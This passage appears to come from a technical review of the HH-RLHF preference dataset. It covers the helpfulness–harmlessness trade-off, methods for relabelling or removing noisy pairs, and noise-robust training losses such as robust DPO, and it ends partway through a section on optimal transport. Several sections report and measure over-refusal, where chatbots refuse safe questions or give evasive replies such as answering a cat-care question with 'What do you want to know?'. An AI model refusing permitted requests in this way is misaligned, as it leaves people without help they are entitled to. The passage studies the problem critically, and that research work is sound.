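Researchers disagree about whether making a model safer necessarily makes it less helpful or whether this trade-off is an artifact of HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues attributed part of the tension to their data, which rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request, and found that the tension shrank as reward models grew. They still expected a real trade-off, with more caution somewhat reducing performance.

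Chehbouni and colleagues think that later researchers have treated this qualified remark as a general rule. They accept that the two aims can conflict, since a purely helpful model would explain how to kill someone and a harmless one would not. But when a model refuses a safe question because it mentions a religion, the refusal is a mistake, since answering would be both helpful and harmless.

The XSTest results support this distinction. OPT refused slightly more unsafe prompts than GPT-2 but about 8 points fewer safe ones, although both were trained on the same data. How many safe prompts a cautious model refuses thus depends partly on how well it can tell them from unsafe ones.

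*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such mistakes to training data more generally. It argues that when a model learns to refuse a harmful request, it also learns to associate refusal with harmless parts of the wording, such as "Can you help me" or "create a video". The paper proposes removing the harmful intent from the training prompts and training the model to answer the harmless text that remains. It reports a better balance between safety and responsiveness than earlier methods. Applying this to HH-RLHF would mean adding ordinary questions about knives, drugs and religious groups, with direct answers as the chosen replies.

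Kumar and colleagues trained three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters on the pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF that passed their safety filter. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero, and their training method produced fewer harmful replies than standard DPO. Safety training on comparisons of this kind therefore need not produce GPT-2's behaviour. The filter may not be the reason, because the models were also larger and newer than GPT-2 and had already been trained as assistants before their safeguards were removed.

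A low score on XSTest is limited evidence. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that XSTest and its larger successors, such as OR-Bench, mostly test each prompt in isolation, so a model can pass on one wording and still refuse a paraphrase with the same meaning. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together, which also catches models that avoid over-refusal by answering everything.

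Most of the over-refusal linked to HH-RLHF looks avoidable, because it concerns questions that have a good and safe answer, and it varies with the model and the data. Even perfect labels would leave a smaller conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix may be cleaning a bathroom or planning to hurt someone, and the prompt may not reveal which. Any policy for such requests gives up some help or accepts some risk. Researchers can't use HH-RLHF to measure the size of this conflict, because no worker judged the same pair of replies for both qualities.

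### Labelling each pair for both qualities

BeaverTails, a dataset from 2023, does include rankings of the same replies for both helpfulness and harmlessness. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, annotators first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each prompt separately on the two criteria. The prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data.

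Labelling each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness shows where the two conflict. For example, a reply that explains which chemicals react may win on helpfulness, while one that only advises opening a window may win on harmlessness. Developers can then choose how to weigh the two, rather than have the weighting depend on how much of each kind of data is in a merged file. Safe RLHF, a method developed alongside this kind of data, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score below a set limit.

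Users of HH-RLHF can copy part of this approach by keeping the folder name with each pair and training two separate reward models. But the helpfulness model would be trained on few attacks, and the harmlessness model on few ordinary requests, such as those for recipes. Combining their scores on a borderline request would therefore mean relying on at least one model that had little training on similar prompts.

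Labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't guarantee that the preferred reply is good, because both replies in a pair can be bad. In BeaverTails, annotators judged 45% of the preferred replies harmful, close to the audit's figure for the harmless subset of HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset with the same two labels, Kumar and colleagues' judge rated most of the chosen replies unsafe. Evasive replies seem to be less common, however. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran their classifier on the BeaverTails conversations marked harmless, it labelled 19% unhelpful.

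The other drawback is cost, since every additional quality needs another judgement. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reduce it by choosing which question to ask about which pair. For each pair and each quality, their method estimates two things:

1. how far the chatbot's current preference between the replies differs from the likely label
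2. how much the resulting update would differ from those that earlier labels for that quality have already produced

It multiplies the two and collects the labels with the highest products. If the chatbot already ranks the more helpful reply in a pair higher, that pair might therefore get only a harmlessness label.

Vu and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF with 1,800 labels per method. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average reward rose only from 8.27 with randomly chosen labels to 8.71, but the reward for whichever quality did worse doubled, from 3.79 to 7.66. That lower reward rose less for the other two models, from 5.43 to 6.74 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 8.54 to 9.13 for Gemma 3. These are automatic scores, so people might not notice the improvement.

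Researchers also disagree about what to do when the two labels conflict. Vu and colleagues cite several methods from 2025 and 2026 that keep only the pairs on which the labels agree, or write new replies that satisfy both standards. Their own method keeps the conflicting pairs it predicts will be informative, and they report that removing all conflicting pairs can make the chatbot worse. A model can learn how to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness only from pairs where the two conflict.

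## Cleaning or relabelling the pairs

Researchers have used reward models, language-model judges and simple rules to find suspect pairs in HH-RLHF. They can then remove a suspect pair, swap its chosen and rejected replies, or soften its label.

Softening, also called label smoothing, treats a label as probably right instead of certain. If d is the score gap r(chosen) − r(rejected), the loss for a pair becomes

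softened loss = −(1 − α) log σ(d) − α log σ(−d)

Here α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 gives the loss for the flipped pair. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap d widens, but the softened loss is lowest at d = log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.94 for α = 0.05 and 1.39 for α = 0.2. Widening the gap past that point raises the loss, so training does not push the model to be very confident about a pair whose label may be wrong.

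Whether to remove flagged pairs or flip their labels depends on how many of the labels are wrong. Suppose a method flags 1,000 pairs and 600 of their labels are wrong. Flipping every label would correct those 600 but make the other 400 wrong, while removing the pairs would discard all 1,000 labels, right and wrong. If fewer than half the flagged labels were wrong, flipping them all would create more errors than it fixed. Flipping also can't repair a pair in which both replies are bad.

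### Four cleaning efforts

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, adjusted labels using the scores of their ten reward models. *Elephant in the Room* introduced a relabelled version called CHH-RLHF, and Yeh and colleagues released one called HH-Clean. Kumar and colleagues filtered the single-turn pairs and combined them with pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to make PiKacHHU.

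These versions differ greatly in how much of the data they change:

| Version | Pairs at the start | Labels reversed | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, flipping the lowest 10% | about 152,000 | about 15,200 | 0 | about 152,000 |
| CHH-RLHF, training set | 76,256 | 20,938 | 3,604 | 72,652 |
| HH-Clean | 160,800 | about 11,400 | about 13,200 | about 147,600 |
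| PiKacHHU, HH-RLHF part | 49,388 | 0 | 45,419 | 3,969 |

#### Adjusting labels by score

Wang and colleagues start from the mean score difference μ, the average gap between the chosen and rejected replies across the ten models. A low μ marks a suspect pair. They tried four treatments:

1. **Flipping:** reverse the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest μ.
2. **Adding a margin:** require a wider score gap where μ is high.
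3. **Flipping and adding a margin:** reverse the lowest 10% first, then apply the margin.
4. **Softening by score:** replace each label with the probability σ(μ) that the chosen reply is better.

The margin changes the loss to

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − μ)

The published formula puts μ outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. Putting it inside the sigmoid gives the behaviour the paper describes. Training on a pair with a μ of 9 then keeps widening the gap between the two scores until it is well above 9. A pair with a μ of −6 has almost no effect at first, but training on it still favours the response labelled as better, so a wrong label can still teach the model the wrong preference.

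Softening labels by score can reverse a pair's preference. The loss is lowest when the new model's score gap equals μ, so the model learns to reproduce the average gap of the ten earlier models. The pair about studying for a test has a μ of −5.86 and gets a target of 0.3%, which in effect flips its label. The pair about a running routine gets 50%, which pulls the two scores together. The new model also learns any mistake that the ten models share.

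Flipping the labels recovers useful information from the worst pairs. Reward models trained only on the lowest-scored fifth did worse than guessing, but models trained on the same pairs with flipped labels did about as well as models trained on normal data.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the whole dataset. With the original labels, validation accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. One pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps at their batch size, so most of the fall came when the model saw the same pairs again. Flipping or softening labels kept accuracy stable. The model trained on the original labels reached a higher peak on the original validation set, but not on labels that GPT-4 had checked, so testing on uncleaned labels can make cleaning look harmful.

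Finally, they used reward models from the end of the first pass to train chatbots based on Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared each chatbot with one trained in the ordinary way, on 100 prompts of each kind:

| Treatment | Attacks: win / tie / loss | Ordinary requests: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 |
| Flipping | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Flipping and margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 |
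| Softening by score | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 |

Flipping a tenth of the labels greatly improved replies to adversarial prompts but made no difference to replies to ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that pairs about harmful requests have noisier labels, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict during training.

Wang and colleagues also released the training pairs with their scores, so users can choose their own cut-off without training ten models.

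#### Four votes from GPT-4

The procedure in *Elephant in the Room* amounts to four rules:

1. Discard pairs with an empty reply or two identical replies.
2. Have GPT-4 choose the better reply four times, ignoring the original label.
3. Discard pairs that GPT-4 considers toxic or on which it splits two to two.
4. Keep the others, marking as chosen the reply that GPT-4 picked at least three times.

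The paper implies the relabelling in rule 4 but does not state it. It counts the "opposite" pairs, in which GPT-4 preferred the rejected reply, as correctly labelled, which makes sense only if those pairs were given GPT-4's label. Comparing a few of them with the original files would show whether their labels were changed.

CHH-RLHF differs from its source mainly in its labels. GPT-4 reversed 29% of the labels in the training set, while filtering rules removed under 5% of the pairs. The source appears to be rm-static, so the training set probably contains no harmlessness comparisons.

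To test the cleaned data, the paper trained two models with DPO and scored their replies with a reward model, Starling-34B. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Model | Training data | Harmless prompts | Helpful prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Original | −10.3 | −10.0 | −10.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Cleaned | −9.5 | −9.7 | −9.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | Original | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
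| LLaMA 7B | Cleaned | −8.9 | −9.0 | −9.0 |

The gains range from 0.3 to 0.8 points. If Starling's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a reply with that advantage would win 57% to 69% of comparisons. As in Wang and colleagues' results, the gains were larger on harmful requests.

#### Treatment matched to the cause

HH-Clean comes from a method that Yeh and colleagues call Source-Aware Cleaning. It uses the votes of their eight-model committee to guess which of their six sources of unreliability affects a pair:

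| Source | Where the method expects it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | Pairs on which no model agrees with the label | Flip |
| Subjective request, different criteria or different thresholds | Pairs with some agreement | Keep |
| Two harmful replies, or two wrong or irrelevant ones | Harmless pairs on which one to three models agree with the label | Remove |

The match is rough because HH-Clean keeps all of the roughly 16,500 harmless pairs on which four to seven models agreed with the label, and annotators found many pairs with two bad replies among these too. Some of the pairs it flips also have two bad replies.

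Yeh and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original data and on the cleaned version, HH-Clean, and GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the comparisons. Because this figure includes ties, the break-even point is above 50%. For example, two equally good models that tied on 20% of prompts would each win or tie 60%. The sampling error is about eight points either way.

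They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the 72% comes from the original test set and the 83% apparently from a cleaned one. Flipping or removing disputed pairs makes a test set easier, so accuracy could rise even if the model had not improved.

#### Keeping only clear safety contrasts

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the replies in the 49,388 single-turn pairs and kept only the 3,969 pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one. Most of the discarded pairs had two safe replies, so they were not defective. The filter turns HH-RLHF into a small safety dataset and discards most of what a model could learn from it about helpfulness.

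The filter also discards pairs with an unsafe chosen reply and a safe rejected one, about 900 of them by Kumar and colleagues' counts. Flipping their labels makes sense because the judge found only the chosen reply unsafe, and it would have enlarged the filtered dataset by more than a fifth.

Kumar and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so their results don't show whether the filter caused the low rates of harmful replies.

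### How a six-model vote works

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Several of the methods use a vote among six public reward models. The pair and scores in the following example are invented.

Someone asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. The chosen reply is "What kind of kettle is it?" The rejected reply suggests boiling vinegar and water, leaving it for an hour, and rinsing well.

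| Model | Score for chosen reply | Score for rejected reply | Vote on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 2.3 | Against |
| B | 0.4 | 1.1 | Against |
| C | 5.0 | 4.6 | For |
| D | −3.1 | −0.2 | Against |
| E | 0.61 | 0.58 | For |
| F | 7.5 | 9.0 | Against |

The vote is four to two against the label. A user would remove or flip the pair under the majority rule, which requires more than half of the models to vote against the label, but would leave it unchanged under the unanimous rule. A three-to-three tie leaves a pair unchanged under either rule.

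Voting avoids combining scores on different scales, but it discards the size of each model's score difference, so model E's 0.03 counts as much as model A's 3.5. The vote also can't show whether the worker misclicked or prefers an assistant that checks before giving advice.

Running all six models over HH-RLHF took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs. Yeh and Li estimate that using GPT-4o instead would cost about $350.

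### Removing compared with flipping

PrefCleanBench tests a cleaning method by its effect on training. For each cleaned version, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen replies and then applied DPO to the pairs, so flipping a pair also changes which reply the model first learns to imitate. A separate reward model scored the resulting chatbot's replies, and GPT-4o compared 200 of them with replies from a chatbot trained on the original data.

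Yeh and colleagues had earlier run many of the same comparisons with the same base model and scorer. The average rewards on HH-RLHF from both studies are:

| Pairs treated | Yeh and colleagues: removed | Yeh and colleagues: flipped | Yeh and Li: removed | Yeh and Li: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the whole committee | 5.49 | 6.00 | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| Disputed by most of the committee | 7.14 | 7.40 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
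| Disputed by GPT-4o | 6.53 | 5.86 | 6.11 | 5.77 |
| Scored lowest by models trained on HH-RLHF | 5.80 | 5.41 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| None (original data) | 5.30 | 5.30 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

In both studies, removing the flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels when GPT-4o or models trained on HH-RLHF picked the pairs. These methods probably flag many labels that are right or arbitrary, and flipping a right label makes it wrong.

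Yeh and Li also examined 50 pairs that the majority rule had flagged in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and both replies tended to be generic or made up. Removing such a pair keeps the model from learning from either reply, whereas swapping the labels would only make the other bad reply the preferred one.

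Flipping was the most effective method in both studies for labels that the whole committee disputed. Most of the human annotators had also disagreed with these labels, so flipping usually corrects them. Flipping also keeps the clear contrast between a good reply and a bad one, which removal discards.

The two studies differ on whether to remove or flip pairs whose labels most of the committee disputed. Yeh and Li found that removal was better, but Yeh and colleagues found that flipping was better and even slightly outperformed Source-Aware Cleaning, which scored 7.32. There is therefore little evidence that matching the treatment to the cause improves on a plain vote. Removal was better on the other three datasets in PrefCleanBench, most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF (8.48 against 3.18), where both replies are often harmful, a problem flipping can't fix.

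Most of the benefit came from removing pairs with only a few votes in favour of the label. In Yeh and colleagues' results, flipping only the unanimously disputed pairs raised the reward from 5.30 to 6.00. Removing about 13,200 harmless pairs with one to three votes for the label as well raised it to 7.32, so the harmless subset seems to account for much of the gain. The results suggest flipping the unanimously disputed pairs and removing every other pair that the majority disputed, but neither study tried this combination.

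#### Why a committee did better than GPT-4o

Removing the pairs whose labels GPT-4o disagreed with raised the reward only to 6.11, compared with 7.29 when a committee decided by majority vote. Yeh and Li attribute the gap to pairs in which both replies are harmful. They argue that a single judge forced to choose would keep about half of these pairs, whereas a committee's votes would be mixed, making it more likely to remove them.

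Their own rule doesn't fit this explanation, because mixed votes often leave a pair in place. If six models voted at random, four or more would oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer pairs than a single judge who guessed. GPT-4o didn't strictly have to choose either, since it rated each reply from 1 to 10 and pairs with equal ratings stayed in the data. Frequent ties on bad replies could explain why it removed too few pairs, but Yeh and Li don't report how often ties occurred.

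### How much to remove

For five of the methods in PrefCleanBench, the user must choose what share of the pairs to remove or flip. Yeh and Li compared different shares for two of these methods. One of the two removes the pairs with the smallest average score gap between the chosen and rejected replies, using eight models trained on HH-RLHF:

| Share removed | Win-tie rate against original data | Average reward |
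|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.00 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 6.14 |
| 20% | 66.5% | 5.93 |
| 30% | 68.0% | 6.33 |
| 40% | 66.0% | 6.06 |

Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20% to 30% of the pairs works best. The win-tie rates fit this conclusion, but they hardly differ between 20% and 40%, and each has a margin of error of nearly seven points. The rewards follow no clear pattern, and removing 20% gave a lower reward than removing nothing. The safest conclusion is that discarding up to 40% of the pairs did little damage.

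Differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance. The model trained on the original data scored 5.30 in one study and 6.00 in the other, although the published DPO settings differed mainly in batch size. The gain from majority removal is more reliable, because Yeh and Li found gains of 0.66 to 1.42 points in all five base models they tried.

Filtering the data can also improve results without checking the labels. One method keeps only the 6,000 prompts that an automatic tagger rates most complex, about 4% of the data. It had the highest win-tie rate on HH-RLHF, 76%, and a reward of 6.72. Part of the benefit may come from applying less DPO, since training on so little data involves far fewer updates. The benchmark has no random subset of the same size to test this. The method also failed on a smaller model, phi-2, where the reward fell from 5.63 to 4.38.

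Filtering can also lower the reward. Another method, which keeps pairs according to how much the prompt helps a language model predict the chosen reply, reduced it to 3.97 on HH-RLHF.

### The circularity objection

In all these studies, models both select the data and judge the result. If every reward model favoured long, detailed replies, a committee of them would contradict the labels of workers who preferred short ones. A chatbot trained without those pairs would write longer replies, and a similar reward model would score it higher even if people liked it no better.

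The models used in this work are closely related through their training data. At least five of the eight models on Yeh and colleagues' committee were trained on HH-RLHF, and several were also trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. *Elephant in the Room* used GPT-4 to relabel the pairs, and its scorer, Starling-34B, was trained on a dataset that GPT-4 ranked.

Yeh and Li reduced the problem by using a scorer that was not on the committee. They repeated the scoring with two others, and majority removal still came first on HH-RLHF. But one of those two is from the same model family as a committee member, and all three scorers could be biased toward longer responses.

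GPT-4o's results count against the simplest form of the objection. GPT-4o used the same instructions to clean the data and judge the chatbots, so if the process were purely circular, it should have favoured chatbots trained on data it had cleaned. The chatbot trained after GPT-4o removed pairs had a win-tie rate of only 49%, among the lowest of the 13 methods.

There is little evidence from human raters. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 samples from HH-RLHF. They describe the agreement as high, but don't report the figure or how often people preferred the cleaned model's replies. A preference rate from 50 samples would in any case have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and that the annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time.

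So the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. A better test would train one chatbot on cleaned data and another on a random subset of the same size, then have people compare several hundred pairs of replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. People would also need to check some of the flagged pairs, because PrefCleanBench can't measure how many wrong labels a method misses or how many correct ones it discards.

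### What cleaning can't add

Removing or flipping pairs adds no new replies to those that Anthropic's models, and occasionally its workers, wrote in 2021 and 2022. Chehbouni and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chosen replies in the harmless subset are acceptable. Removing bad pairs raises the share of acceptable replies but not their number. Flipping adds a few more where the rejected reply was the better refusal, but not where both replies are evasive.

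Filtering cannot add prompts on topics that a dataset omits or covers poorly. In PiKacHHU, malware and cyberattacks account for 2.1% of the training prompts, but 11.8% of the prompts in the three safety benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues used.

Cleaning can also remove legitimate disagreement. A worker who consistently prefers brief replies, or has a stricter idea of harm than most, will often disagree with a committee. Because the dataset has no worker identifiers, researchers cannot distinguish a consistent minority view from carelessness. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

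Relabelling a pair also doesn't change the conversation it came from. If someone flips the labels on an early pair in the helpful subset, the prompts of later pairs still continue from the reply that is now marked as rejected. In the harmless subset, later prompts still contain the replies that workers found more harmful. Changing these prompts, or adding the explained refusals that the data lacks, would require new conversations and new replies.

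## Using training losses that tolerate wrong labels

A user can train with a loss that allows for some wrong labels instead of removing or flipping suspect pairs. The simplest of these losses assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, called the flip rate. This assumption makes the effect of noise easy to calculate.

### How wrong labels shrink reward gaps

Suppose careful raters would prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and each label then has a probability ε of being reversed. The dataset will record A as the chosen reply with probability

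q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.25, q is 0.725. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference probability of p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). Accurate labels would therefore give this pair a gap of 2.94, but the noisy labels give it only 0.97. Clear preferences shrink the most:

| True preference for A | Gap from accurate labels | Recorded preference at ε = 0.25 | Gap from noisy labels |
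|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

At this flip rate, the score gap between two replies cannot exceed 1.10, however clear the preference. The better reply still gets the higher score as long as ε is below 0.5, so the noise would not change the ranking if data were unlimited. With limited data, smaller gaps are harder to estimate, and a large model can memorise the wrong labels.

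For weak preferences, label noise at rate ε multiplies the reward gap between two responses by about 1 − 2ε, which is one half at ε = 0.25. In DPO, the best chatbot depends on the gap divided by β, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β. A lower β could therefore offset some of the shrinkage. For the same reason, two losses compared at the same β may differ only in how far they move the chatbot from the reference model.

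### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Let ℓ(chosen, rejected) be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and ℓ(rejected, chosen) the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO weights the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then adds them, which is label smoothing with the same ε for every pair. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits the method to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. It shrinks the gap a second time instead of undoing the first shrinkage. For the pair with a true preference of 95%, the best gap falls from 0.97 to 0.46.

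Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(chosen, rejected) − ε · ℓ(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.25 this is 1.5 · ℓ(chosen, rejected) − 0.5 · ℓ(rejected, chosen). Suppose the model's implicit reward for the better reply is two points higher than for the worse one:

| Label | Share of labels | DPO loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
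|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 0.13 | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| Wrong | 25% | 2.13 | 1.63 | 3.13 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The robust average of 0.13 is exactly what DPO would give if every label were right. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds for any gap and any flip rate below 0.5.

The same correction appears in the updates. In DPO, each correct label widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, and each wrong label narrows it with a weight of 0.88. If 75 of 100 such pairs are labelled correctly, the total weight narrowing the gap exceeds the total widening it by about 13, so the gap shrinks. Robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε), here 0.5, to every weight. The total widening the gap is then larger by about 12, which is the same net weight that 100 correct labels would give under DPO.

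Each wrong label also has a larger effect on training than before, so the method depends on errors averaging out. This becomes impossible as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.49 the loss is 25.5 · ℓ(chosen, rejected) − 24.5 · ℓ(rejected, chosen), and a small accidental imbalance in the labels produces a huge update. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero, and the labels are random, so no preference can be recovered from them.

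Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error of the trained chatbot for a simplified type of model. The bound implies that robust DPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 4 at ε = 0.25 and 25 at ε = 0.4. If a quarter of its labels were randomly flipped, the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF would be equivalent to about 40,000 clean ones.

The robust loss also has no minimum on a single pair, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the gap widens. Wrong labels on similar pairs normally stop the gap from growing indefinitely, but they may not if a large model memorises each pair separately. This makes repeated passes through the data risky.

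Another option is to put q directly into the loss:

noise-aware loss = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d) ]

Here d is the model's reward gap between the chosen and rejected replies. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, and they did not include it in their experiments. But this loss still has its minimum at the true gap, and it can't exceed log(1/ε) (1.39 at ε = 0.25), so no single wrong label can dominate training.

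### Results for robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their loss on data with a known flip rate. They generated film reviews, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, dropped pairs with similar scores, and flipped 40% of the labels at random, which is the kind of noise their loss assumes. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

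For HH-RLHF they added no flips. They fine-tuned each model, trained it further with each loss, and measured how much its win rate against the dataset's chosen replies improved:

| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Robust DPO came first both times, but the comparison favours it. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates for robust DPO, kept the one with the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same rate for conservative DPO. Any flip rate below 0.5 leaves the ideal ranking of the replies unchanged, so differences in accuracy reflect how training went, and the chosen rate of 0.1 is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

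Yeh and Li found the opposite order in PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama 3 8B with eight preference-training methods, on the original data and on data from which they had removed the pairs a majority of reward models disputed. The average rewards for DPO and robust DPO were:

| Dataset | DPO, original | DPO, cleaned | Robust DPO, original | Robust DPO, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 4.24 | 5.39 |
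| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 4.90 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.81 | 6.16 |

On the original HH-RLHF data, robust DPO had the lowest reward of all eight methods. This doesn't show that its loss is worse, because the published settings use one β and one learning rate for these methods and don't list the flip rate, ε. Robust DPO is identical to standard DPO when ε = 0, and it overcorrects when ε is too high. If Yeh and Li used the same ε before and after cleaning, it must have been wrong for at least one version of the data.

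The comparison is more informative about whether a robust loss can replace cleaning. If robust DPO had already dealt with the wrong labels, cleaning should have helped it much less than it helped DPO. But the gains on HH-RLHF were similar, at 1.15 and 1.29 points, and they were also nearly equal on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Robust DPO's 74.5% win-tie rate on HH-RLHF likewise compares training on cleaned and uncleaned data, so it is not evidence that robust DPO beats DPO.

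### Two reward models that select each other's data

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, treated some labels as more doubtful than others. They recorded each pair's loss over several passes through about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues and trained reward models on different halves of the data. Chatbots trained with the low-loss half won 41% of comparisons on helpful prompts and 64% on harmless ones, compared with 32% and 40% for those trained with the full data.

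In one high-loss pair, a user who has just bought their first cat asks what they need. The chosen reply is "What do you want to know?", while the rejected one starts explaining how to care for the cat. But a high loss doesn't always mean a bad label. Chatbots trained with the high-loss half still won more often than they lost on harmless prompts, 34% to 20%.

A model that discards its own high-loss pairs will tend to keep the labels that match its existing mistakes. Collaborative reward modeling uses two models to reduce this problem:

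1. At the start of each pass, sort the pairs by score gap, with the clearest first.
2. In each batch, have both models calculate the loss on every pair.
3. Train the second model on the 80% of pairs with the lowest loss under the first model, and the first model on those with the lowest loss under the second.
4. After training, keep whichever model does better on held-out data.

Training two 3-billion-parameter models with this method takes about 2.6 times the compute of training a single model. Researchers must still choose what share of pairs to discard, but the method doesn't assume that errors are spread evenly.

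Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF with its original labels and with a further 20% or 40% of them flipped at random. ROPO, another baseline, gives less weight to pairs it considers noisy. Accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set was:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Conservative loss | 68.6% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
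| Robust loss | 69.2% | 65.9% | 56.4% |
| ROPO | 69.3% | 67.5% | 52.8% |
| Collaborative | 72.4% | 70.4% | 61.1% |

The collaborative method does best in every column. The robust loss does worse than the ordinary loss when label flips are added. At 40% added flips, where its corrections are largest, the robust loss trails by 3.6 points.

The paper's larger gains are on RewardBench, where the collaborative model scored 77.6% and the ordinary one 66.5%. Nearly all of the difference is in the reasoning category (82.3% against 63.6%), while the chat scores were identical. The collaborative model's reasoning score also rose as more labels were flipped, reaching 86.2% when 40% were flipped, so it is weak evidence that the method copes with noise. The paper also lists identical category scores for two different ordinary models, one trained on HH-RLHF and the other on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels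 flipped, so one of these rows is probably a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to DPO, with two chatbots selecting pairs for each other. GPT-4 compared the replies with the texts used for fine-tuning:

| Prompts | Added flips | DPO: win / tie / loss | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | None | 80 / 12 / 8 | 84 / 8 / 8 | 80 / 14 / 6 |
| Helpful | 40% | 70 / 17 / 13 | 80 / 9 / 11 | 81 / 12 / 7 |
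| Harmless | None | 65 / 12 / 23 | 73 / 11 / 16 | 69 / 14 / 17 |
| Harmless | 40% | 61 / 30 / 9 | 71 / 12 / 17 | 73 / 13 / 14 |

The benefit is clearest on helpful prompts when many extra labels are flipped. On harmless prompts, the benefit depends on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win, DPO scores 76% with 40% of the labels flipped, above its 71% with the original labels and close to the collaborating chatbots' 77% and 79.5%. The comparisons used 300 prompts, so the margin of error is about five points.

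### Leaving labels out with optimal transport

Pan and colleagues also reject the assumption of a constant flip rate, arguing that annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the match with the smallest total mismatch.

Each prompt and reply is represented by a vector z from a frozen language model. The cost of matching recorded label i to prediction j is

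cost(i, j) = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(label_i, prediction_j)

A match has a low penalty when the two texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. Suppose the data contains many similar polite refusals, all labelled "good" except one labelled "bad". The model predicts "good" for all of them, so the "bad" label has no low-penalty match.

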